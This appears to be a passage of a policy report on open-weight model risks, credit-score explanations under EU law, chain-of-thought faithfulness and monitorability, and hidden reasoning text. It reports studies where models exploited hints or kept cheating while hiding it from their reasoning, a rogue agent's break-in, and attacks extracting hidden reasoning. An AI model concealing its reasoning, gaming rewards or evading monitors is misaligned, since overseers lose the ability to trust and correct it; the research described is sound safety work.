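Since anyone can retrain a downloaded model, some researchers have tried to make retraining harder. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined early defences whose inventors had reported strong resistance to tampering. Small changes to the attack, sometimes just a different random starting point, defeated them. The original tests had measured resistance only to particular attacks, and an attacker can choose others.

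Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data has worked better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text related to biological weapons, then trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing material, the models still showed substantial resistance after 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of such text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards could withstand. But they could use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool.

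In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford reported that filtering training data becomes more effective as models grow. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and removed individual tokens as well as whole documents. For their largest models, filtering tokens was equivalent to cutting the computing power spent on learning medicine by a factor of 7,000. Their models were small compared with GLM-5.3, so the trend may not continue at that size.

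Filtering suits biology much better than hacking, because building a biological weapon requires particular facts that most users never need. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge as writing or repairing the program, so a company that removed this knowledge would have a poor programming model to sell. GLM-5.3 also acquired its new ability in post-training, from a base model that Z.ai had already released. Besides filtering the original text, Z.ai would have had to leave out the practice tasks used in post-training.

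Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.3 on fewer security tasks or published its weights later. A longer delay would have given defenders more time with the model before attackers had it, but neither change would have made a downloaded copy safe.

### What people do with the weights

Some safety research is impossible without weights. AISI has a team that studies models' internal workings and uses open-weight models for part of this. Open weights also make government testing easier. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers, without Z.ai's cooperation and without sending its test questions to a Chinese company. When CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3, Moonshot had not yet released the weights, and the two institutes could run only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. Much of what the public knows about the dangers of GLM-5.3 comes from people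 who could examine it freely.

Another benefit is independence from suppliers. A company that uses a hosted model depends on the developer, which can raise the price, change the model's behaviour or withdraw it. A hospital or law firm may also be unwilling to send confidential records to outside servers. An organisation that runs its own copy avoids both problems, as AISI notes, and pays only for computing. Governments can interrupt supply too. Z.ai promoted GLM-5.2 in June 2026 as an American order was cutting off access to Anthropic's models, according to The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026). No such order can disable a copy that somebody has already downloaded, which is also why people worry about criminals having one.

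The best example of defensive use comes from Hugging Face. In July 2026 the company said a rogue OpenAI agent had broken into its systems. Its staff first tried to investigate with American frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked their requests, Axios reports. They used GLM-5.2 instead. An investigator has to ask what attack code does and how it might have spread, and a filter cannot easily distinguish such questions from an attacker's. Anthropic and OpenAI both let approved organisations use models with fewer restrictions, but a victim may not have time to apply during a break-in.

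This is one incident, and Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing open models. Still, the account shows that strict safeguards can hinder defenders when they most need help. It is weaker support for releasing GLM-5.3, because the less capable GLM-5.2 was good enough for the job. A developer could conclude that defenders need some open-weight model, but not necessarily the most capable one immediately. Closed-model companies could also give incident investigators faster access.

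### Who controls the technology, and who profits

Preventing concentrated power is the clearest argument for open models, according to Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, cited in Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). If a few companies control the only good models, they decide who may use them, for what and at what price. In cybersecurity, they also decide who gets to find flaws first. Z.ai made a similar argument when it launched GLM-5.3, saying that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools without depending on a handful of closed-model providers.

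The argument is strongest where open-weight models are nearly as good as closed ones, since an outdated model is a weak check on a powerful company. But the models that would do most to spread power would also help attackers most, so it is hard to satisfy both Seger's concern and the security concern. Open weights also spread the use of AI more widely than its production. Thousands of people can alter GLM-5.3, but very few organisations could have trained it, and Z.ai can stop publishing its models at any time. If it did, users would keep the old version while the companies with the most computing power developed newer ones.

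Every prominent party to the dispute has money at stake. Anthropic sells hosted access to closed models, so a cheap downloadable rival threatens its revenue. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours caution about open releases. Jensen Huang, who wants more open American models, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips used to run them. Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. CAISI reports that its market value rose from $7 billion to $65 billion by mid-July, although its 2025 revenue was $105 million. Investors were evidently paying for future growth, and a free model that nearly matches Anthropic's is good advertising for Z.ai.

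American developers may also object to how Z.ai built GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai had trained the model partly on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, a practice called distillation. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

None of these interests is evidence that anyone's measurements are wrong. Z.ai's own scores support Anthropic's claim that GLM-5.3 is good at building attacks, and Anthropic concedes that the model can help defenders. CAISI and AISI don't sell models, so their findings are more useful in this dispute, though CAISI is part of a government competing with China over AI.

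## A credit score in Austria: the right to an explanation against trade secrets

When a company turns a person away because of her credit score, European Union (EU) law sometimes entitles her to an explanation of the score. In February 2025 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), decided how much a company must tell the person when it regards its scoring method as a trade secret.

### A refusal over €10 a month

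The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns a woman whom the court calls CK. A mobile phone operator refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by a credit agency, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had rated her a poor credit risk. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment.

The agency went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that it had already told her enough. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score showing very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand.

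In October 2019 a federal court ruled against the agency and gave it two weeks to provide a proper explanation or justify withholding one. The agency provided nothing further. CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the order, but the city declined, saying the agency had already complied. She challenged that decision before Vienna's administrative court, the Verwaltungsgericht Wien. In its request for guidance from the CJEU, the court wrote that the agency's earlier information was very probably false (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2022).

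The Vienna court had appointed a professor to work out what a proper explanation would contain. The professor's list included CK's data, the formula, the value the agency had given to each item, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. It also included the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's. Those scores would let someone check the explanation, since two people with the same data should get the same result.

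### What the agency has to explain

The dispute concerned two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. It allows them only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person consents. If a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to step in, and she can give her side and contest the result. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

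The CJEU read the two together. Nobody can contest a decision properly without understanding the reasons for it, so the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, even if its system is complicated. The explanation must be brief and in plain language, and it must let her tell which of her data the company used.

The CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A very simple formula might still be acceptable if people could follow it. The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which describes how far different personal data would have changed the result.

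The words "actually applied" mattered to CK because they mean the agency has to explain how it arrived at the assessment that the phone operator received, even if it sent her a different score.

### One refusal explained in three ways

In an invented example, a phone company starts every applicant on 300 points. It adds 10 points for each €100 of monthly income and 15 for each year at the current address, subtracts 80 for each unpaid bill, and accepts anyone who reaches 500. One applicant earns €2,000 a month, has lived at her address for two years and has one unpaid bill. She scores 300 + 200 + 30 − 80 = 450, so the company refuses her.

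| What the company tells her | What she can contest | What it reveals of the model | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full formula, including the pass mark | A wrong entry, the arithmetic or the choice of inputs | Everything | Work out the easiest way to reach 500, then misstate an input by that much |
| The weights: +10 per €100, +15 per year, −80 per bill | A wrong entry or the importance of an input, but she can't tell whether a correction would get her accepted | Everything except the starting points and the pass mark | Exaggerate income or time at the address, without knowing how far to go |
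| The smallest change: no unpaid bill | The bill, knowing that its removal would reverse the decision | One fact about her own case | Hide or falsely dispute that bill |

The counterfactual is the easiest answer to understand and reveals the least, but it depends on which changes the company counts as small. The applicant would also have passed with €500 more a month, or after four more years at her address. Suppose the unpaid bill belongs to someone else with the same name. If the company tells her only that she would have passed with €500 more a month, its answer is true, but she may never find the mistake. It would help her to see which data the company used, as the CJEU requires, and to get one counterfactual for each input.

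Counterfactuals also reveal more when people compare them. Suppose the company tells our applicant that she needed a monthly income of €2,500. It tells a second applicant, who has one unpaid bill and has spent four years at her address, that she needed €2,200. A third, with no unpaid bills and two years at her address, needed €1,700. If they guess that the rule adds up points, they can work out that each year at the address lowers the required monthly income by €150 and each unpaid bill raises it by €800. They could then predict the company's decision about anybody. A more complex model would take far more answers to copy.

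Gaming is a more serious problem for some inputs than for others. An applicant can exaggerate her income if nobody asks for a payslip, but she can't easily hide an unpaid bill that the creditor has reported. Paying the bill would also raise her score, but the company should welcome that if people who pay their bills are safer customers. In CK's case, the professor gave date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data behind the score. An applicant could hardly game her date of birth, and she might most want to challenge that kind of input as unfair.

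### A German agency that published its rule

SCHUFA, the main German credit agency, has introduced a score it calls completely transparent. According to PwC Legal, the score runs from 100 to 999 points and depends on twelve criteria, while the old method used about 250 data points. A person with no record of payment problems gets 264 points for that alone. SCHUFA evidently thinks it can stay in business without keeping the rule secret. Gaming the score is probably a limited problem, because much of the information comes from companies rather than from the people being scored.

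Publishing the rule has not satisfied everyone. It shows people how many points each criterion is worth, but the points alone don't explain why it should be worth that many. The consumer federation vzbv (2026) collected complaints from people whose rating had fallen from "very good" to "good", "acceptable" or worse, though they said nothing in their finances had changed. One called the drop neither transparent nor justified.

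Many companies also don't use the new score yet. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, around 25% of the companies that used its older industry scores have switched, and SCHUFA expects about 50% of all corporate customers to have done so by the end of 2026. Until a company switches, a consumer may study one score while the company bases its decision on another, which is close to what CK suspected had happened to her.

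### Who sees the secret

Austrian law normally denied people access to their data when that access would endanger a company's trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a country can't decide the outcome in advance. A company that wants to protect a secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The same applies when an explanation would expose other people's personal data.

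This is a form of confidential access, with the authority or court as the inspector. The GDPR binds the authorities' staff to secrecy, even after they leave. Confidential access would work for the professor's proposed list of scores, since a judge could compare CK's result with other people's without showing her their records. This arrangement also gives a company less reason to fear that one complaint will reveal its method to a rival.

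But the applicant has to trust the inspector, and the inspector needs the skill to recognize a false explanation. The Vienna court needed an outside expert just to specify what the agency should disclose, and a busy regulator may not hire one every time someone is refused a phone contract.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. Article 86 applies when someone uses the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision that seriously affects a person, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include those used to assess people's creditworthiness, except tools for detecting financial fraud.

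Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It should therefore matter most when a person makes the final decision with a computer's help, because Article 22 of the GDPR often doesn't cover such cases. Article 86 places the duty to explain on the organisation that uses the system, so CK could have asked the phone operator directly, although the operator might have known little about how the agency reached its score.

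In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, Article 86 still falls under the general starting date of 2 August 2026. But Article 86 depends on the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and the July 2026 amendments postponed those rules for credit scoring until 2 December 2027. Until then, Article 86 is formally in force but probably of little use to a credit applicant. Even after that date, the Act will cover a privately run scoring system that was already in use only if its design changes significantly.

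### Did anyone get a remedy?

Twelve days after the CJEU's ruling, the Austrian regulator, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the credit agencies' trade body to draw attention to the ruling. But more than five years after winning her order in 2019, CK had only a ruling on what a proper explanation would be. No later decision in her case appears to be public. The GDPR gives her the right to have wrong data corrected, but she first has to find out which data, if any, were wrong.

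An Austrian ruling has since made explanations harder to get. A mail-order retailer looked up a customer's credit score in April 2019, and the customer asked the credit agency for information two years later. The regulator and then a federal court sided with the customer. In June 2026 Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), overturned that result because the lower court had not established that anyone made an automated decision about this customer, and the possibility of one was not enough. This is a reasonable reading of the GDPR, which gives the right to an explanation to people affected by a decision. But the customer may need evidence of how the retailer used the score before the agency has to explain anything, and the retailer holds that evidence.

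German courts have disagreed about the same problem. In April 2025 a Munich court found that there had been no automated decision, so the claimant had no right to an explanation, and it let the agency rely on trade secrecy (Gesetze Bayern, 2025). Later that month, another Bavarian court presumed that a company which pays for a score relies heavily on it, unless the agency shows otherwise (LG Bayreuth, *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall*, 2025). That seems fairer, because the agency can ask its own customers how they use the score.

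A woman in Wiesbaden did win a better explanation. Her loan application had failed after SCHUFA gave her a score of 85.96%, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. In late 2025 the court held that general information was not enough and that SCHUFA had to describe how it had used her own data. According to the court's press release, reproduced by IHK Saarland, the regulator must act against SCHUFA but can choose how. Her case had already led to a 2023 CJEU ruling that an agency's score can itself count as the decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Otherwise, both could avoid accountability, the agency by blaming the lender for the refusal and the lender by saying it did not know how the score was calculated.

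Other people have won more than an explanation:

- A court in Bremen awarded €1,000 to a man who could not rent a home or get insurance because of his SCHUFA score, according to IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules*.
- PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes a Bamberg ruling that stopped SCHUFA from producing a claimant's score by purely automated means and passing it on.
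- In September 2025 the Austrian regulator barred the agency KSV1870 from scoring one complainant for automated decisions without consent, as datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports. The decision, published by the privacy group noyb (2025), also found that KSV1870 had failed to explain its logic.

These remedies seem to rest mainly on Article 22's restriction of automated decisions. None is a clear case of someone reading an explanation, finding a mistake and getting the refusal reversed. So there is little evidence that explanations themselves lead to corrections, although a company that has to explain its scores may correct some errors before anyone sues.

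### What one applicant cannot see

An individual right to an explanation may not reveal unfairness that appears only across many people. In the invented scoring rule, someone who moved a year ago gets 15 points for her address, and someone who has stayed for ten years gets 150. A newcomer who has always paid her bills scores 55 points less than a long-settled resident with the same income and one unpaid bill. Recent immigrants and young people would often get lower scores for this reason. Each could receive an accurate explanation without learning that the others had the same problem.

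A reader of the full formula could notice this pattern but would not know whether it was justified. That depends on whether newcomers fail to pay more often, and checking this takes the repayment records of thousands of customers. Even those records can mislead, because they leave out the people the company refused.

People can pool their explanations. Groups such as vzbv and noyb already collect complaints or bring cases, and since July 2026 the EU's law on collective actions has covered breaches of the AI Act. A single case can also change the rules for everyone, as CK's did when the CJEU rejected Austria's general exemption for trade secrets. But people who complain are not a random sample, so a regulator can use a hundred complaints about falling scores to decide where to look, though not to work out how many scores fell or whether one group suffered more.

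That requires someone to examine the whole system. Under Article 77 of the AI Act, authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain the documents that the Act requires for a high-risk system, which must cover potentially discriminatory effects. If the documents are not enough, the authorities can ask for technical tests. This answers the objection better than pooled complaints do, but the duty to produce those documents for credit scoring also does not start until December 2027.

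## Reasoning text: whether a model's explanations are true, and why companies hide them

An expert can check the explanation of a credit score by applying the same rule to the same data, but nobody can do this for a language model with hundreds of billions of weights. Many models do, however, write out their working in ordinary sentences before answering. This reasoning text, also called chain of thought, may include an attempt, a note that it contains a mistake, and a new attempt.

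Developers train models to write reasoning text mainly because it improves the answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1, the company's first model of this kind, solved 74% of the problems in a difficult school mathematics exam, while the older GPT-4o solved 12%. The text could also help with safety, because a reader might catch a model that is about to cheat. For that purpose it should be faithful, meaning it describes what really led to the answer.

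### The planted-hint experiment

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested faithfulness in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Their experiment works as follows.

1. The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, for example C.
2. They ask the question again with a hint that points to another option, for example A. The hint might be an expert's supposed opinion or what looks like a leaked answer key.
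3. If the model now answers A, they count the hint as having changed the answer. They set the other cases aside.
4. They check whether the reasoning text mentions the hint and relies on it.

If a hint changes 40 answers and the reasoning text mentions using the hint in 10 of those cases, the model scores 25%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 25%, and the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 scored 39%. In a further experiment, models learned to exploit hints after being rewarded for it in training, but their reasoning text mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

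In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the main experiment on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. Young also searched the reasoning text and the final answer a user would see for words connected with the hint, such as "professor". The table gives the results for eight models.

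| Model | Reasoning text acknowledges the hint, according to the judge | Hint words in the reasoning text | Hint words in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 93.8% | 9.2% |
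| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

These scores are mostly much higher than those from 2025, but they are weak evidence that models have become more faithful. Young also retested DeepSeek-R1, and its score rose from 39% to 74.8%. But Young's hints were more explicit, the judge applied a looser standard, and the model itself may have changed. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reported 59% for R1 using different cues. Scores also depend heavily on the judge. When Young replaced Claude with a keyword search backed by a panel of three other models, Qwen3.5-27B's score rose from 68.3% to 98.9%.

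Comparisons within a single study are more reliable. Chua and Evans found that a DeepSeek model without reasoning training described the cue only 7% of the time, so the training seems to have helped. In Young's results, model size explained almost none of the variation, but the kind of hint mattered. The reasoning text acknowledged a stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases, but the model's own supposed earlier answer in only 35.5%.

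The newest closed models are harder to test. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it wrote that it had no viable test of faithfulness, because recent models rarely misbehaved in the ways its tests relied on. Newer Claude models still follow planted hints, though less often when the hint is wrong. But outsiders can read only a summary of the reasoning of the latest Claude, GPT and Gemini models. If the summary doesn't mention the hint, they can't tell whether the reasoning text did.

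### Is an incomplete explanation untrue?

Any short account of a long computation leaves things out, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2026) argues that the hint experiment mistakes this incompleteness for unfaithfulness. Other tests check whether altering the reasoning text changes the answer, which shows whether the model was using the text. For some models, more than half of the texts that failed the hint test passed a different one. Giving models a larger budget for reasoning also made them mention hints far more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. This is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' finding that texts that left out the hint were longer, although the two studies used different tasks.

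The objection is a good reason not to read a score of 25% as a 75% rate of lying, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer. If a lender explained a refused loan without mentioning the unpaid bill that caused the refusal, the explanation would also be incomplete, and the applicant could do nothing with it.

Researchers have also found the problem without planting hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes asking models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both questions and supported each with a different plausible argument. Models trained to reason were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

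### Text that predicts what a model will do

An explanation can sound right without helping readers predict what the model will do. Suppose a model recommends a medicine and writes a sensible paragraph about side effects, but recommends a different medicine whenever the patient mentions an advertisement. Someone who had read only the paragraph would not predict the change.

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that the reverse is also possible. A model doing long multiplication may not write down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its text is then not completely faithful, but a reader who knows that fact can still follow the working. Guan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, therefore measure "monitorability", or how well a monitor (usually another model) can predict some property of a model's behaviour from what the monitor reads.

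In its simplest form, their score multiplies the share of bad cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every case catches all the bad ones but scores zero, because it clears none of the innocent ones.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports results from 13 tests of this kind. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the reasoning text did substantially better than one that saw only the model's actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. One test, which looked for reasoning about pleasing the user, gave very low scores. The researchers also asked models afterwards whether they had used a hint or done something "sketchy". This helped mostly when the monitor could read the reasoning text that came before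 the reply. The replies alone helped less, because models were not forthcoming with the user.

Young's keyword search supports the same conclusion. The final answers of several models almost never mentioned a hint that appeared throughout their reasoning text, so a user who sees only the answer may miss the most useful evidence. But OpenAI's tests each cover one kind of behaviour, and models may identify them as tests.

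Tools that read a model's internals don't depend on the text it writes. One such tool is a probe, a small program that researchers train to predict something from the numbers inside a model while it works. *Reasoning theater*, a paper cited in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), used probes to show that a model's answer was sometimes settled well before its reasoning text reached one, so the rest of the text was partly for show. Other probes have found information about an answer's correctness that the text omits.

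A probe can detect only what researchers have trained it to detect. It also needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders can use one on an open-weight model but not on a hosted one. OpenAI regards reading internals and reading the reasoning text as complementary. That seems right, because someone reading the text may notice a problem that nobody thought to build a probe for.

### More trust, or better-placed trust

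Even a faithful explanation may not help the person who reads it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked people to judge whether reviews of beer and books were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. An AI system about as accurate as the participants gave them advice, in some cases with an explanation. The advice improved people's performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

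Suppose an AI system gives 100 pieces of advice, of which 80 are right. Without explanations, a user accepts 70% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice, or 56 right answers and 10 wrong ones. With explanations, she accepts 85% of the right advice and 75% of the wrong advice, or 68 right answers and 15 wrong ones. She trusts the system more, and she gets more right answers because it is usually right. But she is worse at telling good advice from bad, since the gap between her two acceptance rates has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 10. Her trust would be better placed only if that gap had widened.

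*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly in tasks where people had to make decisions. Whether the AI explained its output made no significant difference.

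Two studies from 2025 found similar effects with language models. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people answers that were right or wrong, with or without explanations and sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources, or when the explanation contradicted itself. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Explanations worded to reflect the model's uncertainty made people's estimates more accurate.

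Most of these explanations were much shorter than the reasoning text of a current model, so the results may not carry over exactly. But they suggest that pages of fluent reasoning could make an ordinary user too confident. Inconsistencies helped people in the study by Kim and colleagues, and reasoning text gives a careful reader more chances to find them. So the text is probably most useful to specialists and automated monitors.

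### How companies hide reasoning text

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning text from the start and showed users a summary written by a model. Simon Willison, a programmer who builds software on language models, wrote in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that he was unhappy with the decision.

Business customers receive the hidden reasoning text encrypted, so they can't read it. Matthew Green, the cryptographer who assessed the attack on HAWK, described the arrangement in *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* in May 2026. When a customer's program sends a request to Claude or GPT, the AI company's servers don't always keep a record of the conversation. The AI company therefore sends the encrypted reasoning to the customer's program, which returns it with the next request so that the model can continue where it left off.

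Green found that encrypted text from one customer's account also worked in another account. OpenAI and Anthropic probably each used a single key for everybody, so the encryption did not keep customers' reasoning text separate. Green reported this to both companies. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce the result, and Anthropic saw no security implications.

By August, other researchers had turned Green's idea into a working attack on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (Schneier, 2026), they recovered 182 passwords or other credentials from 315,320 pieces of encrypted reasoning that developers had posted publicly. The developers could not check what they were posting because the text was hidden from customers too. The researchers told the companies about the attack before publishing.

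### Copying a model from its answers

Companies hide reasoning text partly to prevent distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but they object when a competitor does it through customer accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil its models.

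| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, programming, use of software tools |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming, use of software tools |

DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning text. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through network addresses, payment methods and other records, but it competes with all three companies, and outsiders cannot check most of this evidence.

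Such attempts have continued. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes one that began in early July. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing their hidden reasoning, without breaking the encryption. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, from October 2026, gives early evidence that new defences left distillers with 90% to 99% less data.

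The idea that explanations help people copy a model is older than reasoning text. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, studied explanations that state how much the output would change if each input rose slightly. Consider a simple model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

*f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

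Each ordinary answer gives a copier one equation, so she needs *n* answers to work out *n* weights. An explanation shows how much the output rises when each input alone rises by one. That amount is the input's weight (*w*₁ for the first input), so a single explanation lists all the weights. For a model of this kind that recognises handwritten digits from 784 pixels, one explanation replaced 784 answers.

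Explanations also made more complicated models easier to copy, but they helped less. A copy of a small neural network reached 95% accuracy on the digits after 10 queries with explanations, compared with 1,000 without. For two larger networks that sort photographs, explanations reduced the number of queries needed about tenfold. Blurring the explanations by averaging them over similar inputs gave practically no protection. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such attacks, includes a later method that uses explanations to copy a model without the original training data.

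We can learn little from these figures about how easily someone could copy Claude, because reasoning text does not list a model's weights. Reasoning text still helps a copier by giving the new model worked examples. A student model trained on the reasoning as well as the questions and answers can learn to imitate the steps, instead of having to work out how to get from question to answer.

### Commercial reasons and safety reasons

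In 2024 OpenAI listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons for hiding o1's reasoning text. Willison took this to mean that the company didn't want rivals to train on the text. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* was presenting distillation as a safety issue. The company makes three safety arguments of unequal strength.

One reason for hiding reasoning text is that distillation spreads dangerous abilities without the safeguards. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises an experiment in which OpenAI trained student models on programming and defensive security tasks. Students that learned from the exact reasoning text did better than those that learned from summaries. This supports showing only summaries, but OpenAI ran the experiment itself, and the result would matter just as much to a company that cared only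 about its sales. Hiding the text also may not delay attackers for long, because open-weight models have been only months behind closed ones at hacking.

Another argument for hiding reasoning text is that it may contain things users should not see. The researchers Schneier quotes found dangerous information in some hidden reasoning even when the model's visible answer refused the request. This is a sound reason to filter the text or withhold it on certain subjects, but not to hide the reasoning behind a spreadsheet formula.

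The third argument for hiding reasoning text is that it helps keep the text informative. If customers could read everything, a company would be tempted to train the model to write reasoning that looked polite and responsible. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tried something similar in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), penalising a model whenever its reasoning text showed an intention to cheat. The model went on cheating but stopped writing about it. OpenAI therefore tries to avoid putting strong training pressure on the text. It examined two large runs of ordinary training, which rewards only the results, and found no noticeable drop in monitorability, though later runs could still show one.

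This last argument is the most persuasive because it would hold even if there were no competitors. But it supports leaving the reasoning text alone in training, and hiding the text only makes that easier. A company could instead publish awkward reasoning text and accept the embarrassment.

A company that cared only about safety would probably hide less than these companies do. It might withhold reasoning text only on dangerous subjects, and still show that text to customers whose identity it had checked. Current practice is closer to hiding everything from everyone, as a company that cared only about competition would do. OpenAI could fairly reply that dangerous subjects are hard to separate, since a model trained on the text can learn general skills even from harmless programming tasks. The commercial and safety reasons are probably both genuine, and here they support the same policy.

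O'Shei complains that customers pay for the hidden reasoning text and need to see it when a model works on its own for long periods, because it often gives the first sign that something has gone wrong. Defences against extracting the text seem to be improving. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier requests succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. This improvement also makes it harder for outside researchers to test whether the reasoning is faithful.

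### Showing the text only to inspectors

A company could publish summaries and let appointed inspectors read the exact text. Such confidential access would address most of the worry about copying, because inspectors need far less text than distillers do. Young's experiment ran each model 3,486 times, 498 without a hint and 2,988 with one. Even the smallest distillation campaign that Anthropic reported, DeepSeek's, was about 43 times as large.

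An inspector could repeat the hint experiment on the raw text and compare the text with its summaries to see what they leave out. She could also ask for the training records to check whether the company had rewarded the model for reasoning that merely looked good. These checks would not pressure the company to make the text presentable to the public, though it might be tempted to polish the text to impress the inspector.

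The inspector would also need to know that nobody had edited the reasoning text, and hash commitments could help with this. The company could send a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, with each answer. If a customer's AI agent deleted the wrong files, the customer could give the hash to the inspector, who would check it against the text the company produced. A match would show that the text had not changed since the answer was sent, but not that it was a faithful account of the model's reasoning.

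An inspection may take weeks, which is too late for a customer whose agent is about to delete a database. She has to rely on the company's own monitoring or use a model whose reasoning text she can read. For now that mostly means an open-weight model. Young was able to test twelve of these without asking their developers for permission.

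## Anthropic's risk report and METR's review: public reporting against confidential access

Outside inspectors already read some of the AI companies' confidential records. In 2026 Anthropic showed METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, the internal version of a report on whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe, and gave everyone else a redacted version. METR's review helps us judge how much readers can learn from a redacted report, but part of what companies publish depends on the law.

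### What the law makes developers publish

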